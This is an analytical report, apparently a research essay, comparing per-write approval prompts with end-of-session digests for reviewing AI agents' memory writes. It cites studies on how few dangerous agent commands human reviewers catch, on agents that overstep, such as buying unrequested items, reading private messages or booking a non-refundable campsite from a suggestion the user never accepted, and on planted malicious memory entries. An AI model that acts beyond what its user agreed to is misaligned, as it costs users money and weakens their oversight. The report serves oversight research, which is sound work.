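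Pielot and Rello asked 30 volunteers to turn off notifications on all their devices for 24 hours and compared this with a normal day. They had first planned a week, but many people refused to take part for that long. Without notifications, people felt less distracted and more productive. But they also felt less connected to others, and some worried that they weren't replying as fast as people expected. Even so, almost three-quarters of the volunteers said they meant to turn some notifications off in future, and half were still doing so two years later.

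Most of that worry shouldn't carry over to memory review, because nobody is offended when a user approves a memory hours late, but the habit of checking might. Pielot and Rello describe a study by Iqbal and Horvitz in which 20 office workers turned off their email alerts for a week. Most of them looked at their email less, but some looked more often than before, and all 20 turned the alerts back on afterwards. A user who has found a harmful memory in a digest might likewise start opening the list every half hour, which would interrupt her about as often as the prompts did.

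### What a digest leaves for the person to do

The experiments on notifications probably overstate what a digest would save. Someone who gets 20 notifications at once can glance at them and clear them all, because most don't need a response. Each memory does need one, and if the user clears 20 memories at a glance, nobody has reviewed them. A digest therefore removes interruptions but leaves the user with just as many decisions, whereas batching notifications can reduce both.

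When a user is absorbed in other work, each prompt takes her seven to 60 seconds, of which she spends an estimated three to 15 deciding. A digest could save the remaining four to 45 seconds per entry. If she is just waiting for the agent, the same subtraction gives a saving of zero to five seconds. If she is away, there are no interruptions for a digest to prevent.

A digest can reduce the number of decisions in one case, when the agent revises a memory before the session ends. An agent might store "user prefers bullet points" at two o'clock and change it to "user prefers bullet points in meeting summaries" at three. With per-write prompts, the user has to review both versions, while a digest can show only the final one. How often this happens depends on the agent and is easy to count from a log of its writes.

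A digest has two drawbacks that reduce these savings. The first is the time it takes to open, however many memories it lists. A user who is closing the session anyway may need only five seconds to open the list and see what it covers. If it arrives while she is busy with something else, it is also an interruption like any other. Five to 60 seconds per digest seems a reasonable range.

The user also has to spend time on each entry recalling what happened. The earlier estimate was five to 60 seconds per decision for someone who comes back to a waiting prompt, compared with three to 15 for someone with the conversation fresh in mind. The difference, two to 45 seconds, is roughly how long it takes to recall one entry. It should be near the low end if the list shows the remark that led to the entry, and nearer the high end if she has to search the conversation for it. Entries from the same conversation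 may also take less time when reviewed together, since she only has to remember the occasion once. McFarlane's players finished their tasks faster in batches, but they were matching coloured shapes, which required no memory of earlier events.

The evidence behind these savings and costs is uneven:

| | Effect of a digest compared with per-write prompts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions during other work | Saves 4–45 s per entry | Experiments measured the harm from other kinds of interruption, and the seconds are estimates |
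| Interruptions while waiting for the agent | Saves 0–5 s per entry | Inferred |
| Stress and concentration | Some improvement with a few batches a day | Fitz and colleagues measured it for phone notifications, from people's own reports |
| Deciding | No saving, unless the list merges repeated changes | Bailey and Konstan measured no saving for questions between tasks, and the effect of merging is inferred |
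| Opening the list | Costs 5–60 s per digest | Inferred |
| Recalling what happened | Costs 2–45 s per entry | Inferred, partly from how programmers resume work after a break |

A longer digest reduces the opening time per entry, but not the time needed to recall each one. Suppose each prompt interrupts a user for ten seconds, and she needs 15 seconds to recall each entry in the digest. She then spends more time on the digest than she would have spent on prompts, whether it holds three entries or 30. If the digest shows her original remark next to each entry and recall drops to three seconds, she saves seven seconds per entry. If opening the digest takes 30 seconds, she saves time overall once it has at least five entries.

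## How many bad memories reviewers catch in prompts and in digests

Answering prompts and reading digests are worth the time only if reviewers catch bad memories. The detection rate is the share of bad memories that a reviewer rejects or corrects. Nobody seems to have measured it for memory writes in either design. In the most similar large experiment, most people who had a chance to stop a dangerous command let it through.

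### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. In manual mode, it asks the user before running a command, such as one that installs software or deletes files. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. In auto mode, a second AI model checks the commands, so the user sees few prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the company's evidence for the change, including an experiment on the manual prompts.

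Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a practice environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

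Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is about two percentage points either way. The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of them had reached 50 prompts. Those who had may have been clicking faster from the start.

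Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%. Neither number measures how many harmful commands users catch. If 3% of commands were harmful and users rejected exactly those, they would approve 97% of prompts and still catch every harmful command. The tester study makes that hard to believe, but the approval rate alone can't rule it out.

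Users respond very differently to plans, in which the agent describes the steps it intends to take before it starts. They reject 39% of them. This seems to favour digests, which also put several items in front of the user at once, but plans differ from command prompts in content and timing as well as size. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while the typical prompt shows a raw command on a single line. A plan also tends to arrive when the user has just asked for something and wants to see what she will get, whereas a digest arrives after the work, when she may be about to close the program. The 39% suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't measure how many harmful ones they catch, since a user may reject a plan only because she wants the work done differently.

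The experiment applies only partly to memories. The testers had nothing to lose, while a user might review memories more carefully because they will affect her own work. Most memories are also plain sentences, which are easier to read than commands. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a memory such as "user prefers bullet points" may be wrong only because it is too broad, so a reviewer can read it attentively and still approve it.

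Anthropic was also testing its own replacement for the prompts, and no outside group seems to have repeated the experiment. The company was more cautious in its earlier post, where it reported that its checking model had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. It also wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action by hand. The testers' low figure describes people who click through prompts, so it doesn't show the best a person can do.

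### People catch more when bad requests are common

A smaller experiment had a much better result. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who didn't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the agent attempted, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

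The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven unwanted ones, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers. They spent about eight seconds on each of the 18 prompts (142 seconds in total), within the three to 15 seconds estimated earlier for a decision. They also let the agent complete 94% of the necessary actions, so they weren't just refusing everything.

Several differences could explain the gap. More than a third of the requests were unwanted, so participants soon had reason to expect more. The session lasted only about 11 minutes, so they had little time to get bored. The prompts also described each action in everyday language. Low stakes can't account for the gap, because neither these participants nor Anthropic's testers had real money or data at risk.

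The results also varied by action. Seven of the 34 people let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling, but 30 let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but it looked helpful. Reviewers may likewise catch some bad memories more readily than others. A line about sharing customer data should make a reviewer stop, while "always confirm flights by phone" would probably pass, even if the user had asked for it only once.

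Reducing the number of prompts didn't help in this experiment. Another 35 people first set a rule for each of four kinds of action, choosing whether the agent could go ahead, had to ask or must never do it. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. But when they were asked about an unwanted action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. The comparison isn't exact, because people saw a prompt only if their own rule called for one. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that users who get fewer requests will read each one more carefully.

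### Why reviewers miss bad items

One reason reviewers miss bad memories in prompts is habituation, the weakening of attention to a prompt that someone has seen many times. A user who has seen the same box 40 times with a harmless request recognises its shape and presses the key before reading the text. Habituation can spread from one kind of prompt to another. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research in which people accepted consent dialogs out of habit because the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate. Even if an agent writes only five memories a day, a user who has already answered 60 similar-looking prompts for shell commands may no longer be paying attention when the first memory prompt appears.

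Reviewers can also approve quickly for other reasons. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners decide about permissions, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than from growing trust in the agent. These causes need different remedies. Changing how the prompt looks may help against habit, but it does nothing for someone with a deadline.

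Bad items are also easy to miss because they are rare. Someone who has found nothing wrong in 100 requests expects nothing wrong in the next, so she searches it less thoroughly and needs stronger evidence before she objects. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. It can happen without boredom or fatigue, and checking less carefully may even seem sensible to the user. If one prompt in 200 is bad and each takes eight seconds to judge properly, she has to read for almost 27 minutes to find the bad one.

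In Anthropic's results, testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, which suggests that habituation during the session wasn't the main problem. They may have brought the habit of approving from other work, or they may not have expected anything dangerous. A digest would probably weaken the habit, since the user sees one list instead of 30 boxes, but bad memories would be no more common, so the user might still not expect them.

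How common bad memories are depends on where they come from. Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, had people label 120 candidate memories, drawn mostly from recorded agent runs on their own project. About 44% were not safe to store automatically. These candidates were mainly lessons that agents had drawn from their work. A memory that records a user's direct correction should be right far more often. People reviewing lessons would therefore be in a position more like that of Yan's participants, while those reviewing corrections would be closer to Anthropic's testers.

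*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) examines how many requests a system should send, comparing one that refers five actions a day to a person with another that refers 500. The second system's routine requests use up the attention the person needs to catch a dangerous one, even though the system looks safer. A prompt to approve a memory about a date format therefore takes a few seconds and also makes the user slightly less likely to read the next prompt.

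Reports from actual use show what happens when people tire of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. User review played a part in 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt lacked information the user needed, for example because it named a script but didn't say what the script would do. (Some reports belong to both groups.) People rarely complain publicly about a harmful command they stopped in time, so these reports can't give a detection rate, but they do suggest that prompts often fail because nobody sees them.

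Anthropic's usage data for Claude Code also show harmful actions getting through manual approval. Among sessions flagged by the company's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, perhaps for different kinds of work, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference. Many users also skip the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with them turned off, and 62% of users have either used that setting or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.

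### What a list can reveal

Some bad memories look fine until the reviewer sees them next to others. Suppose an agent saves "user wants summaries under 100 words" on Monday and "user wants every objection recorded with the speaker's name" on Thursday. Each may accurately record what the user said, but the agent can't follow both after a long meeting, and a reviewer has to see both to decide which should take priority. Reviewers also need to see memories together to catch duplicates, or the gradual drift towards cheerful summaries in the earlier example of the meeting-notes agent. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* makes the general point that the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie outside that action.

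Overly broad memories may be easier to catch in a digest, where reviewers see them next to other memories. Research on joint evaluation, in which people judge several options side by side, supports this. In a 1996 experiment by the psychologist Christopher Hsee, people priced second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one, an average of $24 against $20. People who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one. A torn cover is easy to judge alone, but it's hard to tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot without a comparison. How broadly a memory applies may also be hard to judge alone. "User prefers bullet points" doesn't look too broad until a reviewer sees it next to "for meeting summaries, user wants action items in a separate section",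 which is limited to meeting summaries.

Comparing entries can also mislead reviewers. A slightly wrong entry may look acceptable beside a terrible one. If three entries agree, the reviewer may take this as confirmation when all three came from the same mistaken document. Qi and colleagues tested this problem in simulations of agents that share a memory store, deliberately including copied and outdated claims. When a rule stored whatever agents repeated most often, about 60% of the memories it accepted were wrong. A digest therefore helps with duplicates only if it shows where each entry came from.

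The period a digest covers also limits what a reviewer can catch. A digest of one afternoon's entries can reveal a contradiction between two of them, but not between one of them and an entry from last month, and drift over three months would be almost impossible to see. To catch those problems, the reviewer also needs to see older memories. A per-write prompt can do some of this by showing the proposed entry alongside any stored entries on the same subject. That would expose a direct contradiction at once, if the software finds the right entries.

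Lists of past events can also make people reconsider what they have already allowed. Almuhimedi and colleagues (2015), in *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!*, gave 23 Android users a tool for changing what data their apps could access. A week later, the researchers began sending them summaries of how often apps had collected data such as their location. In response, 95% of the participants reviewed their permissions again, and 58% restricted some of them further.

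A permission request couldn't have contained that information, because nobody knows on the first day that an app will ask for a location thousands of times. A memory digest could similarly report that the agent relied on a certain line in 14 sessions this week. However, the study was small, and it counted changes without checking whether they were good. Participants also received the summaries without having to remember to look for them.

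### What radiologists gain from reading in batches

Doctors in breast cancer screening have for years compared reviewing images in batches with reviewing them between interruptions. A radiologist looks at a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. Nearly all the images are normal. A radiologist can read them one at a time between phone calls and other patients, or save them for an uninterrupted session.

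*Batch Reading and Interrupted Interpretation of Digital Screening Mammograms* (2021) compares nearly 60,000 standard digital mammograms read either in batches or when radiologists could be interrupted. For every 1,000 women, radiologists called back 99.8 and found 4.27 cancers when reading in batches, and called back 113 and found 4.44 cancers when they could be interrupted. Only the difference in callbacks was statistically significant. With tomosynthesis, a newer method that produces a three-dimensional image, batch reading again led to about 13 fewer callbacks per 1,000 and made no measurable difference to the number of cancers found.

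Other comparisons found a similar or weaker effect. AuntMinnie's *Immediate mammo read offers little more than instant gratification* covers research by Sujata Ghate and colleagues, who found that radiologists ordered more additional images when the patient was waiting than when they read in batches. *Impact of Immediate Interpretation of Screening Tomosynthesis Mammography on Performance Metrics* reports no significant difference in callbacks or cancer detection. So batch reading sometimes reduces false alarms, with little sign that it changes how many cancers radiologists find.

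In *Changes in Reader Performance During Sequential Reading of Breast Cancer Screening*, Abbey, Bandos and colleagues (2024) estimated that radiologists' false alarm rate fell from 11.5% on the first examination of a batch to 9.4% after three, after adjusting for differences between patients and readers. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that the radiologists detected, did not change significantly. In memory review, a false alarm is a good entry that the reviewer rejects. If the results carry over, a digest might save some useful memories that an annoyed user would have refused in a prompt, but it wouldn't catch more bad ones.

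Very long batches may slightly reduce detection. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings in Norway and estimated that sensitivity fell from 88.6% at the tenth image in a batch to 85.9% at the 150th. They suggest this is partly the prevalence effect, because a long run of normal images makes the reader expect fewer cancers. Their count leaves out cancers that both radiologists missed, so true sensitivity was lower. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied 360 specialists in England reading the mammograms of more than a million women. They found no fall in detection over 200 cases without a break, although the specialists sped up from 74 to 55 seconds per case and called back fewer women.

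In these studies, people found rare targets, present in fewer than one in 100 cases, far more often than Anthropic's testers did. But radiologists have years of training, a life may depend on their answer, and they spend about a minute on each case. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also note that people may perform differently in experiments because nothing is at stake, which is another reason not to treat 13.6% as a fixed human limit.

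The comparison with mammograms omits both the main advantage and the main disadvantage of a digest. Each mammogram belongs to a different woman, so reading them together can't reveal contradictions between them, as reading memories together can. A mammogram also contains the same information hours later, but by the end of a session a user may have forgotten the remark that a memory came from.

### Forgotten, unopened or approved all at once

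Programmers forget even code they wrote themselves. Krüger and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Remember This Source Code?*, asked 60 open-source developers how well they knew files they had worked on and compared the answers with the record of their changes. Familiarity declined with time, partly in line with the forgetting curve that psychologists use to describe memory for simple material, and also depended on how often a developer had edited the file. Most of that forgetting happened over much longer periods than the hours between a memory write and an evening digest, so the study supports the idea that reviewers remember less by the time they read the digest, but it can't be used to estimate how much less.

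Whether a memory is wrong can depend on a small detail of the occasion. When a user types "Use bullet points instead", she knows whether she means this summary or all summaries. By the time she reads the digest that evening, she may remember only that she once asked for bullet points, so an entry saying she always wants them looks correct. Showing her original remark next to the entry helps, but the wording is the same whichever she meant. She needs to recall why she typed it, which is clearly easier if the prompt appears within a few seconds of the remark.

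A user can't catch anything in a digest she doesn't open. The detection rate for the whole design is therefore

share of digests opened × detection rate in the opened ones

If users open half of their digests and catch 40% of the bad memories in those, they catch 20% of the bad memories overall. There seem to be no published figures for how often people open memory digests, but anyone who runs such a system can count them. Turning off prompts lowers the detection rate in the same way. If a quarter of sessions run without prompts, a detection rate of 13.6% would fall to about 10%, assuming that those sessions contain a quarter of the bad memories.

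A reviewer can open a digest without reading it. Many companies ask managers to confirm every few months which of their staff still need access to which systems. A manager may receive hundreds of lines, nearly all of them correct, and a button that approves everything. Security specialists often complain, from experience rather than measurement, that managers just press the button. A long memory digest is very similar in that the list is mostly correct, the reviewer has forgotten the details, and nobody will notice soon if she skips it.

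The button probably does more harm than the digest's length. Radiologists who read 150 mammograms in a row lose little accuracy, and they have to give a decision on each. Long batches may be a problem with more demanding material. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, which studied scans with more images per patient, found that accuracy tended to worsen in batches of more than 50. A digest of nine or even 30 entries is shorter than that, but its reader is less motivated than a radiologist, so 50 is better seen as an upper bound than as a target.

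Zhong and colleagues nevertheless recommend reviewing changes together at the end. Their experimental file system keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user approves them, and it shows the final result of the session instead of each command. They argue that users then make fewer decisions and understand them better. In eight of 11 tests with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the agent mistook the change for part of the task, so it stayed in the list, where the user could reject it. The tests do not establish whether a user would have done so.

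### Careful reviewers disagree too

So far, a missed memory has meant one that the reviewer would have rejected if she had been paying attention. But even attentive reviewers don't always agree on which memories are bad. Qi and colleagues gave two reviewers 133 candidate memories from the work of two coding agents. With each memory, the reviewers saw the evidence for it, any evidence against it, and the setting where it was supposed to apply. They labelled each one as safe to store, unsafe, or in need of further review.

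They chose the same label for 78 of the 133, or 58.6%. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, and Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Qi and colleagues report 0.208, which implies that two people assigning the labels at random, each in the same proportions as before, would have agreed on about 48% of the entries. Even with all that evidence, the reviewers agreed on only about 11 percentage points more.

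Most of the disagreements were about whether to reject a doubtful memory or send it for further review, which makes the result less worrying. The two reviewers never agreed that a memory was safe, and after resolving their differences they judged 114 unsafe, 19 in need of review and none safe to store automatically. Many of the memories recorded what an agent had tried on a single problem or presented routine test output as proof. Qi and colleagues had also picked these memories because they were likely to cause trouble, so ordinary ones should be easier to review.

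A user who judges a memory about her own preferences has another advantage over these reviewers, since she is the authority on what she wants. This doesn't apply to facts about a shared project, where two colleagues may reasonably answer the same prompt differently. A digest sent to both would at least let them see that they disagree.

### Detection rates for an estimate

Comparing the two designs requires an estimate of how many bad memories reviewers catch with each, but the evidence allows only rough ranges. The ranges below are guesses, and they cover only memories that a reviewer could recognise as bad from the entry and the remark it came from.

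| Situation | Detection rate | Where the range comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A few prompts a day, each just after the remark | 30–60% | Yan's 60% as the upper end, lowered because bad memories are usually rarer |
| Prompts among dozens of similar ones | 5–20% | Anthropic's testers, at 5% to 17% |
| A short digest with the original remarks | 25–60% | Same care as with a few prompts, less some forgetting |
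| A long digest with an "approve all" button | 0–20% | Inferred from complaints about access reviews |
| Prompts turned off, or a digest nobody opens | 0% | By definition |

Users will catch almost no contradictions or drift from a prompt that shows one line in isolation, however closely they read it, but a digest that includes older entries gives them a fair chance. For all other bad memories, the attention a request gets seems to matter more than whether it comes as a prompt or in a list. If users catch 45% of these memories when they read a short digest but open only one digest in three, they will catch 15% overall, about the same share as Anthropic's testers caught.

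## What an unreviewed memory can do before the digest is read

If the memories in a digest are live, the agent can act on any of them before anyone has looked at them. How much this matters depends on the exposure window, which is the time the agent spends working between writing a live memory and having it reviewed. Time when no agent is running doesn't count, because a stored line has no effect then. Suppose an agent stores "customer meetings need no redaction" at four o'clock on Friday and stops work at five. If the user deletes the line on Monday morning before restarting the agent, the exposure window is one hour, even though the line existed for almost three days. If the agent also runs a two-hour job every night, the window grows to seven hours.

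### The length of the window

Take a session in which the agent works for T hours and writes memories at an even rate. After writing one at time t, it works for another T − t hours before the session ends. The user reads the digest after a further delay of L hours, again in agent working time, so the window for that memory is T − t + L. Since t is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and T, T − t averages T/2, and the mean window is

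W = T/2 + L

If the user reads the digest as soon as a three-hour session ends, a memory from that session goes unreviewed for an hour and a half on average. If she runs another three-hour session first, the average rises to four and a half hours. The delay before she reads the digest can easily matter more than the length of the session, because a digest can stay unopened for weeks, and if she never opens it, the memories are never reviewed.

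With a per-write prompt, a memory would be live for an average of about two and a half minutes before she reviewed it, if she responded as quickly as the office workers at Microsoft did to instant messages.

Agents write memories at an uneven rate. An agent new to a project may write most of its memories in the first half hour, which brings the mean window close to T + L. An agent that looks back over the conversation after finishing its work writes them all at the end, which shortens the mean window to about L.

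### When the agent reads its store

The formula assumes that an agent can use a memory as soon as it writes it. This isn't true of Hermes Agent, which loads a frozen snapshot of its memory files when a session starts. If the user reads the digest before the next session, there is almost no window in which an unreviewed memory can affect the agent, however long the session lasted. If she misses the digest, the entry stays in the system prompt for the whole next session.

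Long sessions may weaken this protection. Hermes treats a Telegram or Discord chat as one continuous session, which survives restarts and can run for weeks. According to Nous Research's documentation, the snapshot never changes during that time. But *How Hermes Agent Actually Remembers*, a blog post by ahammadnafiz based on the program's code, reports that Hermes rebuilds the prompt from disk after it compresses a long conversation to save space. Just before compressing, Hermes also asks the model to save anything worth keeping. If the report is right, new entries go straight into the prompt of a running session. Anyone who relies on the snapshot should check what prompt their version sends after a compression.

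Other agents search their store while they work, or their software attaches relevant entries to each message. A new memory can re-enter the conversation within minutes, so the full formula applies. The entry adds little at first, because the conversation still contains the same information. It matters more once the software removes the older part of the conversation.

OpenAI's *Context Engineering for Personalization* describes an AI travel agent that saves notes during a session. When the software trims the conversation, it puts these notes into the system prompt, so a wrong note can steer the rest of a long session. After the session, a background job merges the notes into permanent memory, which the agent loads at the start of the next session. OpenAI calls this merging the "most sensitive and error-prone stage" because it can preserve speculation or introduce contradictions. A digest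 for such a system should list the merged entries, because a user who approved only the original notes would not see errors added by the merge.

When parallel agents share a store, an unreviewed memory also reaches agents that never saw the conversation behind it. They read "customer meetings need no redaction" without the remark showing that it applied to only one meeting. All of them are exposed to the memory until the digest is read, so the mean exposure for n agents is n × (T/2 + L) agent-hours. Nous Research advises against pointing two Hermes agents at the same memory directory, since each would build on the other's entries until the files held something nobody had intended.

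For three-hour sessions, the mean exposure windows are:

| How agents read the store | Digest read when the session ends | Digest read after one more session |
|---|---|---|
| One agent loads it at the start | 0 hours | 3 hours |
| One agent searches it while working | 1.5 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Five agents search it while working | 7.5 agent-hours | 22.5 agent-hours |

### The chance of acting on a bad memory before review

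An agent may never use a memory during its window. Suppose several agents share a store for a three-hour session, and the user reads the digest at the end. Between them, the agents use each memory twice an hour on average, at random times. With u uses an hour, the chance that a memory goes unused for s hours is e^(−us). Averaging over all the possible writing times gives

chance of use before review = 1 − (1 − e^(−uT)) / (uT)

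Here uT is 6, so a bad memory has about an 83% chance of influencing the agents' work before the user can reject it. On average, the agents use it three times before then. The chance is almost 100% for a memory written in the first few minutes and 39% for one written 15 minutes before the end.

Reading digests more often helps less than one might expect. With a digest every hour, the chance is still 57%. To bring it down to 10%, the user would have to read one about every six minutes. If the agents make nine memory writes in the session, digests that frequent would interrupt her more often than per-write prompts.

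The chance is much lower for memories that agents rarely need. An entry that they use once every five hours on average has a 25% chance of being used before the session ends. A delay of L hours before the user reads the digest raises this chance, because it multiplies the probability that the entry goes unused by e^(−uL). If the user runs another three-hour session before reading the digest, the chance of use rises from 25% to 59%.

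The rate of two uses an hour is an assumption that anyone running such a system can replace with a count from the logs. Real uses come in bunches. An entry about date formats may apply ten times to one report and then not at all for a week. At the same average rate, bunching makes it less likely that any use falls inside the window. Many uses also do little harm, such as adding unwanted bullet points to a summary.

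### Suggestions that agents store as instructions

Some bad memories record a wish the user never expressed. Suppose an agent tells a user that it will accept an invitation for her, and that from now on it will accept every invitation when her calendar is free. She doesn't respond to this and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. When another invitation arrives months later, the agent should ask her, because she never agreed to the rule, but by then its memory may list the rule as her preference.

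Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, wrote 160 scenarios of this kind into invented histories of 18 conversations each. They ran the histories through two complete agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, each with two language models. These are the results for suggestions that the user had ignored:

| Agent and model | Share that reached the store | Share of those recorded as confirmed or as fact | Rise in acting on them when memory was on |
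|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes, Qwen | 65% | 97% | 14 points |
| Hermes, DeepSeek | 22% | 86% | 6 points |
| OpenJarvis, Qwen | 41% | 98% | 11 points |
| OpenJarvis, DeepSeek | 29% | 100% | 4 points |

The agents left many ignored suggestions out of their stores, but they recorded 86% to 100% of those they kept as confirmed information or facts about the user. Multiplying the first two columns shows that 19% to 63% of all ignored suggestions ended up as false facts. Memory did help with arrangements the user had accepted, reducing unnecessary questions about them by 6 to 24 percentage points.

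The test conditions probably made storage more likely than usual. Hermes reviewed its memory after every conversation, and Chen and colleagues switched on OpenJarvis's memory service, which is off by default. A language model also did the scoring. But ignored suggestions are common in practice. Users didn't take up 24% of the assistant's proposals in a collection of real chats that Chen and colleagues examined.

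In one scenario, an assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors over ones read by celebrities, and the user responded by asking when her passport would expire. LangMem, LangChain's memory software, stored the suggestion as her preference and added an example of a choice she had never made. All four models in the test then followed this supposed preference when she wanted another audiobook. A reviewer could easily approve such an entry. A user who has forgotten the exchange needs the digest to show who proposed the idea and what she replied in order to catch the error.

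Agents can also combine true facts into a false one. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, give the example "The user moved to Boston because of the new job". A conversation might establish the move and the job but not that one caused the other. They checked 400 memories that two memory systems wrote from existing sets of conversations. Between 17% and 21% contained a claim that the earlier conversation didn't support, even after a wider search for evidence. These figures are approximate because language models did most of the checking.

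### Actions that a late rejection can't undo

In another of Chen and colleagues' scenarios, an assistant suggested booking campsites automatically whenever they became available, and the user never agreed. A later booking required a non-refundable deposit of $95. Three models asked the user first when they were given the memories that one system had originally stored. After the researchers added the old suggestion to those memories, all three made the booking. The tools were simulated, so nobody lost money, but a real user who deleted the suggestion while reading the digest that evening would already have paid the deposit.

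How often the agent is expected to use a memory is therefore a poor guide to the risk. The agent might consult the campsite line once a month and still cause more harm than by using the wrong date format 50 times. For memories that allow an agent to spend money, send messages or delete files, even a short delay before review may be too long.

Software can limit this harm by checking actions as well as memories. When Chen and colleagues labelled the campsite suggestion as unaccepted, two of the three models went back to asking, but the third still made the booking. They then built an add-on that records what the user has agreed to and checks that record before any action with outside effects. With LangMem as the memory system, the add-on cut unauthorised actions from 30% to 9% of the relevant cases for DeepSeek and from 44% to 8% for Qwen. The user still has to answer a question when the check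 stops an action, but agents generally take fewer actions with outside effects than other steps. She can also judge a $95 payment more easily than an abstract rule about campsites.

### Copied mistakes and derived memories

A bad memory can also shape records and memories that stay in the store after the user deletes it. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that store each completed task and look up similar ones when they start a new task. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern the paper calls experience-following. This helps when the stored work was right, but when it was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake and store the result as a second bad example.

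They compared several rules for what to store, and two of their three agents did worse when they stored every attempt than when they stored nothing new. The first agent, which writes code to answer doctors' questions about patient records, answered 13.0% of the questions correctly when it stored every attempt, 16.9% when it stored nothing new and 38.9% when it stored only correct attempts. For the second, which plans a car's path, the success rates were 32.5%, 40.5% and 50.9%, in the same order. The third, which classifies attacks on computer networks, improved only slightly when it stored attempts selectively.

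The best results came from a simulated reviewer that never made a mistake, because Xiong and colleagues compared each attempt with the known correct answer. A person reading a digest can't do that. They also worked mainly with GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model, although two stronger models showed the same copying. The stored items were records of whole tasks. A one-line preference gives an agent less to imitate than a task record does, but it applies to more kinds of work.

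A derived memory is one that an agent writes based partly on an earlier memory. Suppose the agent reads "customer meetings need no redaction" and sends unredacted notes to a whole department, and nobody complains. It might then store "the sales team receives full customer notes". If the user later deletes the first memory, the second remains, and nothing in its wording links it to the first.

An agent follows a faulty rule, the software stores a record of the work, and the agent later draws a new rule with the same fault from that record. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this cycle error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Deleting the original rule changes neither the record nor the new rule.

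In one experiment, agents wrote guidance for each task from records of past work. Some discarded the guidance afterwards, while others stored it for later tasks. Discarding it gave better results in all four comparisons. With one model, Llama-4-Scout, agents completed 54.7% of simulated household tasks when they discarded their guidance and 26.7% when they kept it. In the other three comparisons, discarding the guidance improved results by 3 to 12 percentage points.

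These results don't prove that reproduced errors caused the difference, since stored guidance might also do harm because it doesn't fit the next task. Wang and colleagues found that faulty rules were associated with earlier ones, but they don't call the connection causal. Nobody reviewed the stored guidance, so the experiment shows what can happen when a digest goes unread. A careful reader might have prevented some of the damage.

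### Cleaning up after a late rejection

Rejecting a bad memory after an agent has used it can still help if the reviewer can tell which memories are bad. Xiong and colleagues also tested a rule that deleted stored tasks once agents had used them several times with poor results. When the software judged those results against the correct answers, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% for the patient-records agent and from 63.3% to 67.7% for the network agent. When a language model judged them instead, the network agent's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because the model sometimes deleted good examples.

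To find the entries that a bad memory has influenced, the software needs their provenance, a record of where each one came from. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, tested how much provenance helps. He planted 30 malicious entries of five kinds in a memory store and tried seven ways of removing them. Each method's score ran from 0 to 1 and combined how many bad entries it removed, how many useful ones it kept and whether the bad ones came back. Doing nothing and wiping the whole store both scored 0.

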